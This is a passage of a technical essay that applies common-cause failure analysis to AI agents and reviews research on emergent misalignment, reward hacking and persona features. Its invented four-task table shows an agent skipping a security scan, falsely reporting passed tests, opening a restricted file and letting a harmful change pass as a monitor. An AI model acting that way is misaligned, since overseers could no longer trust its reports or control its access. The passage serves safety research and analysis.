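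If a system has a safe state, designers can also make it stop when redundant items disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. This design can work even when both programs are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways.

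Engineers fill in an FMEA worksheet one failure at a time, so safety standards add separate reviews for shared causes. ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, includes an analysis of dependent failures. This analysis covers common causes and also cascades, in which one item's failure makes another fail.

SAE's guideline for civil aircraft, ARP4761A, describes three reviews. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each area of the aircraft for equipment that could interfere with its neighbours. In a particular risks analysis, they take an event such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre and trace everything it could damage. In a common mode analysis, they take failures treated as independent in the safety argument, such as those joined by an AND gate in a fault tree, and check for anything that could cause them together, including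 errors in specification, manufacture and maintenance. A reviewer of the two relief valves would ask who calibrates each one and by what procedure, and would find the coupling factor even if nobody had noticed the error in the procedure.

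## How one learned goal can cause failures in many tasks

A reviewer looking for shared causes of failure in a coding agent will find one immediately, because all of its tasks run on the same weights. This isn't alarming by itself, since two cooling pumps of the same design may still fail mostly for separate reasons. The worry is that training has left something in the weights that causes failures in many tasks.

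### From shared weights to separate failures

The argument has four steps:

1. One set of weights serves every task. When the agent finishes a program and starts on a report, the text it works from changes but the weights don't.
2. Training can leave in those weights a disposition toward some outcome.
3. The disposition influences which action the model chooses, whenever one of the available actions favours that outcome.
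4. Tasks offer different actions, so the same disposition can lead to a false report in one task, an overstepped permission in another and a skipped check in a third.

The claim about training is the weakest part of this argument. Instead of a single goal, training could produce a collection of narrow habits that share only a network, such as tampering with tests in coding tasks and flattering people in conversation. An analyst could then give each habit its own row in the worksheet, and the analysis would lose very little.

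There is some reason to expect a model to learn a broad disposition rather than a trick specific to one task. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so it has many chances to strengthen a disposition that raises the score in many kinds of task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes this argument about reward-seeking, a model's tendency to act on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Working out what the grader rewards helps in almost any graded task, unlike a trick that fools only one set of tests.

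InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was supposed to be helpful, truthful and harmless. According to Shah and colleagues, its goal was instead to be informative, even when the information is harmful. A goal like that could affect the answer to almost any question, so it has a wider scope than the goal of their sphere agent.

### One goal in four tasks

Suppose a company's coding agent has learned the goal "make the score look good", and the company uses it for four jobs:

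| Task | What makes the score look good | Failure mode | Cause an analyst might enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login page | No warnings from the security scan | Agent skips the scan and insecure code goes in | Insecure code in the training data |
| Repair a program | A report that all tests passed | Agent reports a pass that didn't happen | Misreading of test output |
| Speed up a database | Fast times on the benchmark queries | Agent opens a restricted file to see the queries in advance | Permissions too loose |
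| Monitor a second copy of the model | Few complaints about blocked changes | Monitor lets a harmful change through | Weak monitor |

The entries in the last column are all different. The agent would also behave well wherever honest work was the easiest way to get a good score, so the company could watch it do hundreds of ordinary tasks without noticing a problem.

Højmark and colleagues measured something close to this invented goal. A model seeking the grader's approval and a model doing what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. Any difference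 in how the copies then behaved showed whose preference the model followed.

The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. Each version was then trained on documents describing what the grader rewarded. One test forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main change was the drop to 9% when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

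The model also tended to follow the grader's preference in trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, this tendency grew during training, while the model's preferences among other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. The trend varied between evaluations, and all of them involved code, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of tasks. For example, a model might seek reward when it writes programs but not when it chats.

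### The shared-goal model

How much should one failure change an analyst's expectations about the others? In the shared-goal model, one hidden variable, G, records whether the goal is present. Suppose that it is present with probability 0.01, that each of the four failures then has probability 0.5, and that each has probability 0.005 if the goal is absent. Once the value of G is fixed, the failures are independent, so the goal is the only thing that connects them. All the numbers are made up. The probability of any one failure is

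P(F₁) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995, or about 1%.

Imagine 10,000 companies, each with an agent that it trained separately. The goal is present in 100 of the agents, and 50 of those file a false report. Of the other 9,900 agents, about 50 also file a false report, for ordinary reasons such as misreading the output. So a company that catches its agent in a false report should raise its probability that the goal is present from 1% to about 50%. The probability that the agent will also overstep its permissions becomes

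P(F₂ | F₁) ≈ 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.25, or about 25%.

If the failures were independent, the probability of another failure would have stayed at 1%. After two different failures, the probability that the agent has the misaligned goal is about 99%, and the probability of a third failure is about 50%. All four failures occur in about one agent in 1,600, compared with one in 100 million under independence.

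The average number of failures per agent is the same in both cases, since each failure has a probability of 1%. With the shared goal, the failures are concentrated in fewer agents, so the chance of seeing any failure is lower (2.9%) than under independence (3.9%). An early record with no failures is therefore slightly more likely if the failures share a cause. The mathematics is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of programmers, except that the agent's disposition varies instead of the difficulty of the input.

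*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns against simply adding up the probabilities of individual failures and recommends methods that represent dependence. One is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. The paper's example includes a node for AI misalignment. The shared-goal model is a very small Bayesian network, with an arrow from G to each failure.

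When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assess a deficiency that could have affected every redundant component in a group, they already adjust the probability of a common-cause failure to reflect it. In their experience, this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the deficiency's significance.

The 25% depends heavily on how strongly the goal affects behaviour:

| P(failure) if the goal is present | P(one given failure) | P(another failure after seeing one) |
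|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

In the last row, the goal makes each failure ten times as likely, but seeing one failure barely changes the probability of the next. Agents without the goal are so much more common that a failure is much more likely to have an ordinary cause.

The probability of 0.01 describes the company's uncertainty about whether its agent has the goal. The agent either has it or doesn't, and starting a fresh copy doesn't change that, because the copy has the same weights.

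### How a learned goal differs from silt

When silt wears out two pumps, a mechanic can open them and find the damage. An agent with a wrong goal has no broken part, since the network does what training shaped it to do. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also ran exactly as written, but they failed because their programmers had reasoned wrongly, whereas an agent with a wrong goal may work out the right answer and still act differently. More training in how to read test output won't help if the agent already reads it correctly.

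Silt also affects both pumps in much the same way, so an engineer who compares the two failures will soon suspect the water. But a learned goal produces failures that look unrelated. Nuclear analysts, who mostly group components that do the same job, would be unlikely to group the database task with the monitoring task.

The failures may also be months apart. Training is the conditioning event, like the bad seal on the pump's control cabinet, and each task can supply its own trigger, such as a deadline the model can't meet honestly or a test it can't pass. Two such failures in different departments look unrelated, and the people who investigate them may never meet.

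Finally, an agent may respond to the safeguards around it, whereas silt behaves the same with or without a filter. Højmark and colleagues found cases in which models recognised a choice between grader and user as a test and picked the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. This is one reason Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far different safety techniques share failure modes.

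### Where a goal would fit in NUREG/CR-5485

An analyst can draw an intrinsic dependency in the fault tree and use a parameter to cover typical residual causes. A learned goal is not clearly an intrinsic dependency, nor is it a typical residual cause.

The design shows that the tasks share weights. If the file holding them became corrupted, every task would fail, and an analyst could diagram this dependency as easily as a shared power supply. But the diagram would show only that a learned goal could affect every task, not whether the model has such a goal.

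An analyst might try to find the goal by looking inside the network. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) made some progress on an easier problem. They gave an open coding model with 32 billion parameters a list of steps to program and found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that encode the next step. When they copied the output of these heads into a prompt in another programming language, the model usually carried out the copied step in that language. They could also turn the output into a plain description of the next step. Three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began the step, more than 90% of these descriptions were right.

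The method is far from being able to detect misaligned goals. The steps were written in the prompt, so the researchers knew what to look for. When they cut the 122 heads off from the instructions, the model mostly still responded correctly by using other heads. Its performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250. On 39 simple tasks where the model had to infer a rule from examples, the descriptions were right 36% of the time. For a model with emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training), Sen Sharma and colleagues offer only individual examples. In one, a user complained about her husband, and before the model began to answer, the method produced a description of advice to take drastic action.

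Some evidence also suggests that a goal-like representation can affect a model's behavior. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Researchers can therefore sometimes find part of such a mechanism when they know which one to look for, but they can't yet inspect a model's weights and certify that it has no misaligned goal.

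Wishart and colleagues advise modelling a known cause directly, but that advice would apply in full only once someone could confirm that the goal exists. For now, the goal belongs with the residual causes. No one has a database of deployed models with known wrong goals from which to estimate a beta factor, so the best available compromise is to draw the goal explicitly, as the shared-goal model does, and admit that its probabilities are judgements.

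### The objection that models have no unified goals

Many researchers doubt that current models are consistent enough for one learned goal to cause failures across many tasks. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine leading models in three simulated jobs, each with a dilemma that had two defensible answers. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak but has been told to wait for legal review. The team wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. A model's success in one scenario didn't predict its competence in another, and no model had a coherent policy across all three.

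Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models from 2025 the same questions at least 30 times and split the errors into bias, a consistent tendency toward a particular wrong answer, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. Variance's share of the total error, which they call "error-incoherence", rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were often no more consistent on hard questions. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they think this makes research on reward hacking relatively more important.

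Critics quickly objected to the paper. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM complains that it switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion.

In the shared-goal model, suppose that an agent fails a task with probability q and that each attempt scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With squared errors, the total error is q, the bias part is q² and the variance part is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the total error, is 1 − q. An agent whose goal makes it fail a fifth of the time is then 80% "incoherent", even though the goal makes failure forty times as likely as the 0.005 probability for an agent without it. We can't tell from the variance within one task whether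 failures in different tasks have a common cause.

The argument depends on a disposition that influences the model's choices in several tasks and persists from one use of the model to the next. The disposition need not determine every choice, amount to a plan, or occupy one place in the network. The rewording results are evidence against strong dispositions in the dilemmas that Libert and colleagues chose. But those dilemmas gave the model no score to pursue, and a disposition that only certain wordings trigger would also look like instability.

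Doubts that a goal could last are often based on studies of goals given in the prompt. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents can't yet hold steadily to a goal over long contexts, which currently reduces the risk of deception. But in that paper, goal drift means departing from the instructions in the system prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that their model kept rereading the task description to work out what to do next, so it makes sense that a model can lose track of instructions as the text gets longer. A model doesn't need to reread a disposition in its weights, because the weights are the same at every step. An agent might even drift from its instructions because of such a disposition.

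### Three predictions

If one disposition causes many failures, a single intervention should shift many behaviours, including some it didn't target. The invented documents about graders are one example, since changing one belief altered choices across a range of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward. Its coding choices moved toward the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But wide effects are not guaranteed, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models developed emergent misalignment consistently across random seeds.

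If a shared goal causes these failures, models that file more false reports should also skip more checks and overstep more permissions. Testing this requires many models, or many saved versions of one model, because the goal is constant within a single model. Researchers also have to rule out explanations that involve no goal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 224 programming problems in which programs written by different AI models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but hard problems are enough to explain that result. A correlation between false reports and skipped checks would be better evidence for a shared goal if it held among models of equal ability.

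The remaining prediction is that **correcting one symptom leaves the rest.** This is weak evidence by itself, because it would also be true of unrelated faults, just as repairing a pipe joint doesn't fix a pump. The two cases differ in how likely the other failures are after the repair. Suppose the company catches its agent in a false report and adds a script that reruns every test. In the shared-goal model, false reports stop, but the agent still has a 25% chance of overstepping its permissions. If the company could remove the goal, that chance would fall to 0.5%.

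*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) provides some support from an earlier stage, the preparation of training data. The researchers generated data from agents instructed to misbehave, filtered out the harmful actions, and trained models on the rest. The models still became misaligned, perhaps because traces of the tendency were spread throughout the data, although the experiment didn't identify what in the data transmitted it. Højmark and colleagues explain why correcting a finished model could also fail. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for false reports, it may learn only that graders now check reports, and continue to seek reward everywhere else.

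## Experiments in which one change in training shifts many behaviours

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly produced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, and some have traced it to structures inside the network. Their experiments are the best evidence so far that a single disposition can cause many different failures, although the dispositions they found look more like characters than goals.

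### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset, which paired about 6,000 coding requests with insecure code that the requests hadn't asked for. According to Nature Asia, which summarised the study when *Nature* published it in January 2026, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of its answers to philosophical questions described humans serving AI.

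Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), so the cause wasn't simply more training on code. Betley and colleagues also kept the insecure code nearly identical but changed the apparent reason for writing it, rewording the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, considers this the control that defines the phenomenon.

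The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. An analyst who relied on the eight questions would overestimate the failure rate.

When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 23 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness, and 13 on a set of neutral sentences for the model to complete. The two open models that showed the effect consistently each had more than 200 billion parameters. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training early.

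*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a more sceptical account, describing the effect as brittle. In its experiments, training on a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the apparent recovery depended largely on the length of the training responses. When response lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Features that turn misalignment up and down

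In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result to bad advice. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in single fields such as health, law or car maintenance. Each copy became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers in the same fields did not. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

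Wang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained OpenAI's o3-mini with only a score that rewarded wrong answers, instead of examples to copy. A score contains much less information than a written example, so they inferred that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then tested each one by adding it to the model's activity or subtracting it. The one with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting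 it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Training on bad advice also weakens features that favour good behaviour. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), restoring a single feature associated with the ordinary assistant reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

None of these features controls misalignment in general. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on different bad datasets also misbehaved in different ways.

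In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from three families. About a fifth of the features they selected could make a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad data never made more than 35% misaligned. The 62% is a best case, because the researchers chose the steering strength that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Steering with random features, tested in three of the models, made an average of 0.2% of answers or fewer misaligned.

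Subtracting a feature sometimes reduced a model's rate of misalignment to about 1%. But in two of the four models, the feature that was best at causing misalignment failed to remove it across all the training topics. A feature can therefore be enough to cause misalignment even if fine-tuning didn't cause it through that feature.

### A structure that was there before the bad training

Nadaf tested both halves of the causal claim using a structure taken from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker.

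That activity is a list of 5,120 numbers at each point in the text. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured the difference between the two readings. These four directions define a subspace. Two unrelated subspaces of this size would overlap by about 4/5,120, or 0.08%, but the overlap between domains averaged 51%, 657 times as much. Writing style explains little of this, since the shared persona structure overlapped a matching style structure by only 18%.

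Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting this subspace from its activity throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model, which had received no bad training. As the strength of the addition increased, the rate rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, the last of which is higher than in the fine-tuned model. A random addition of the same size had no effect. A mechanic could make a similar case that silt wears out pumps by filtering the water and seeing the pumps last, then adding silt to clean water and seeing them wear out.

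The filter worked much less well on a model that was already misaligned, where it removed only 36% of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the weights after training also failed:

- Nadaf tried to remove the disposition while keeping the model's ability to portray a bad character. The ability suffered more than the disposition did.
- Subtracting the persona component from the weight changes made by training achieved nothing useful, because that component was only 0.3% of the total change.
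- Stopping certain weights from writing to the subspace seemed more promising, but misalignment came back at the same injected dose as before the edit, and about 97% of the structure had re-formed inside the space that Nadaf had cleared.

All three edits relied on the same way of translating the subspace into weights, so a different translation might succeed.

The deletion that produced the 0.0% result also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Perhaps the deletion removed a disposition toward misalignment, or left the model unable to portray a bad character and so able to learn almost nothing from the training data. A model trained on good advice kept its full score under the same deletion, but Nadaf gives this little weight because the score is based on how aligned the answers are. All the results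 come from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, so nobody knows whether the structure dates from its original training on text or from that later stage.

Models trained separately on different bad data do seem to end up using much the same machinery. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In each copy they picked the five attention heads that did most to push the model's activity in a misaligned direction. Three of the five were the same in all three copies. They then replaced the output of the five heads with the original model's output:

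| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three copies also started from the same weights, so the experiment doesn't show that models from different developers would share a weakness. The result is a concern for a company that fine-tunes one model into both a coding agent and its monitor, since using different training data may not prevent the two from having the same faults.

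### When a model learns to cheat

A company would have no good reason to fine-tune its coding agent on thousands of insecure programs, but it could easily reward cheating by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in the company's production training environments also showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated evaluations.

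Outsiders couldn't check this directly because they had neither the model's weights nor the details of its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and coding problems that had three loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes.

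The models learned to cheat in most runs, but their misalignment varied from test to test. After training on the documents, one 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 65% of the time in a test that gave it a chance to frame a colleague. It interfered with monitoring in only 4% of cases and gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions 2.5% of the time. A larger model scored 15%, 15% and 2.7% on the same three tests.

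The misalignment may have had causes other than cheating. Two of the models became more misaligned after reading the documents, before they had cheated. The smaller model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run with the loopholes closed. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model with only three loopholes to learn can memorise them without acquiring a general tendency to seek reward, but they haven't tested this.

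Wang and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, which checks for malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Yet it deceived more and was more likely to undermine oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active than before. The coding agent with the goal "make the score look good" could have the same profile. It might file false reports for months without saying anything sinister, so a company that tested only for sinister remarks would clear it.

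### Why the misbehaviour spreads

The cause of the spread is still contested, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) acknowledges. The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The data imply bad intent | The same output does no broad harm if the request gives an innocent reason for it |
| The model infers a persona it can already represent | Activating that persona causes misalignment without any bad training |
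| The spread is a by-product of optimisation | Harmless training moves the same behaviours, and spreading bad data over more topics doesn't amplify the effect |
| The model asserts what it represents as false | Harmless falsehoods cause misalignment too, especially if the model doesn't believe them |
| The machinery for representing personas degrades | Role-play becomes cruder and less consistent |

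The explanations based on intent and persona are compatible. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a malicious assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious assistant is twice as likely as an honest one to write a given piece of insecure code. Ten such examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about even. If the user asked for insecure code, an honest assistant is just as likely as a malicious one to write it, so the odds don't change.

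Real training is less tidy than this. Even after training on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only one time in five on the questions chosen to show the effect. But the theory also explains cases that involve no harm. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century.

Nadaf's injection experiment supports the persona explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also supports it, with the finding that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions will later draw misaligned answers. The educational control gives more mixed support. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code framed as educational. The insecure version pushed the model harder toward misaligned answers,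 but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. After full training, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time and models trained on the insecure version did so 1.8–5.2% of the time, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

So much of the change comes from fine-tuning of any kind, as the by-product explanation predicts. Optimisation may also favour general bad behaviour over narrow bad behaviour. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the training algorithm finds it easier to reach a solution that behaves badly in general than one that behaves badly in only one area, because the general solution fits the data better and is more stable. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules to find a narrower solution that fitted the data equally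 well, with little success.

Nadaf also split a fixed amount of bad data among four domains. On the main measure, which is based on the probability the model gives to misaligned answers, this had more effect than the separate parts would predict. The result is fragile because one comparison changes sign when the measure also includes aligned answers. In the model's actual answers, misalignment was 27% with four domains and averaged 15% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. A mixture of harmless data from four domains gave 1%. The experiment is decent evidence that the harmfulness of the data matters, and weaker evidence that variety increases misalignment.

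The results that the persona explanation has most trouble explaining come from *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on false but harmless answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematical answers became more obviously wrong, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to more than 60%. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the model's answers and what it still represents as true.

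They also taught the model the same false facts in two ways, by instructing it to assert them or by describing a world in which they were true. The instruction caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, but persona measurements of the training data could not be used to predict which version would cause more. This undermines the measurements as a warning system. It weakens the idea that the model infers a persona less, because someone who keeps asserting what they know to be false is a liar, and a model could infer such a persona from the data.

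In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a morality questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the change. Costa and Vicente think this damage can occur alongside a shift toward a worse character.

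### From a persona to a goal

A misaligned persona meets most of the definition of a learned goal. Training instils or selects it, it lasts from one conversation to the next, and it affects the model's choices on many subjects. But the experiments don't establish that it steers toward an outcome. A model playing a cartoon villain can recommend a bank robbery in one answer and praise a dictator in the next without either answer serving any purpose. In most of the tests, the model gave opinions or advice and had no chance to pursue a plan over several steps.

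Marks and colleagues leave open whether an AI assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes entirely from its persona. One possibility is that the network is like a simulator that runs the character and has no aims of its own. Dangerous goals should then look like familiar human traits, such as ambition or resentment, and researchers could search for the corresponding features. The other possibility is that the network has its own aims and plays the character because doing so serves them. A model could then have a persona with no bad traits and still have a misaligned goal, which those searches might miss.

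A persona could still cause failures on several rows of an FMEA, because failures can come from a shared disposition without being part of a plan. Foresight matters to whether the agent would time its failures or work around its safeguards.

A greater limitation is that researchers caused most of these cases deliberately. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health dataset or three-quarters of the code dataset was wrong. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. The experiments on reward hacking and false facts are closer to what might happen by accident, but researchers set up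 the conditions for those too.

In the shared-goal model, the experiments give some evidence about how likely each failure is when the disposition is present, but almost none about how often ordinary training produces the disposition. They also suggest that the probability differs greatly from one failure to another. Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of test prompts. The rate ranged from zero in some groups to nearly half in others, so using 0.5 for every row is too simple.

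## How closely misaligned behaviours vary together

Failures in real models probably fall somewhere between fully independent and all caused by one learned goal. To find out where, researchers have mostly given many models the same tests and checked whether the models that do badly on one test also do badly on the others.

### A common factor across models

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattery, strategic deception and self-preservation. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it sticks to its criticism. Another AI model graded the responses from 1 to 5, and in a check on 50 scenarios its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters.

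Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which looks for a single score per model that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in all the behaviours. The best such score accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the next best added only 7.8%. The 60.2% is largely another way of expressing the average correlation. If every pair of n behaviours had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be

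(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

which is 55% for 37 behaviours and a correlation of 0.54.

A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the common score. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.963, while self-preservation had the only negative loading, −0.113. Squaring that loading shows that the common score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in self-preservation, so an analyst could infer almost nothing about the self-preservation row from a good record on honesty. Sandbagging, or deliberately hiding an ability, also had a low loading (0.232), but nearly every model got top marks for it, which left little variation to explain.

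The common score may partly measure competence. Among the 19 models rated on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, the common score and the index had a correlation of 0.72, so they share about half their variation. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that 24 models are few for an analysis of 37 behaviours, and that developers may simply apply similar training to all the behaviours.

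At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found much weaker connections. They compared 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations. The average correlation between the models' rankings on two evaluations was 0.107. To see whether chance could explain this, they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models 10,000 times, and 95% of the shuffled averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3–20.8% in the shuffled data. (The shuffled figures are well above zero because with so few models, some evaluations agree by luck.)

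Jagadeesh and colleagues also removed the part of each score that they could predict from the model's ability in science, mathematics and programming. The average correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component still accounted for 28.8% of the variance. Ability therefore explains some, but not all, of the connection.

Part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.107 probably comes from the choice of models. Models from one company share much of their training, and when models differ less, noise hides more of any correlation between behaviours. The choice of tests may matter too. Petrova and Burden used the same grader throughout, so any bias in it would affect all 37 behaviours, whereas the OpenAI evaluations had many formats and graders. Two of OpenAI's evaluations, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly even though both measure reward hacking. If tests of the same behaviour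 don't correlate strongly, a low correlation between different behaviours is weak evidence that those behaviours have separate causes.

### How harmful fine-tuning shifts eight behaviours

Those comparisons cover finished models, whose training differed in many ways at once. The EMERGE benchmark, introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measures what changes when researchers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data. The researchers trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested all 104 combinations for deception, flattery, hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous advice, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data.

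Some of these behaviours were common before the fine-tuning, so the researchers measured each increase as a share of the room that was left:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after training on harmless answers. In all but one case, the harmless answers responded to the same prompts as those used in the harmful training.

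The eight behaviours mostly moved together, with 77.5% of the variation on one component. The researchers summarised the pattern as an effective number of dimensions,

D = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₈²)

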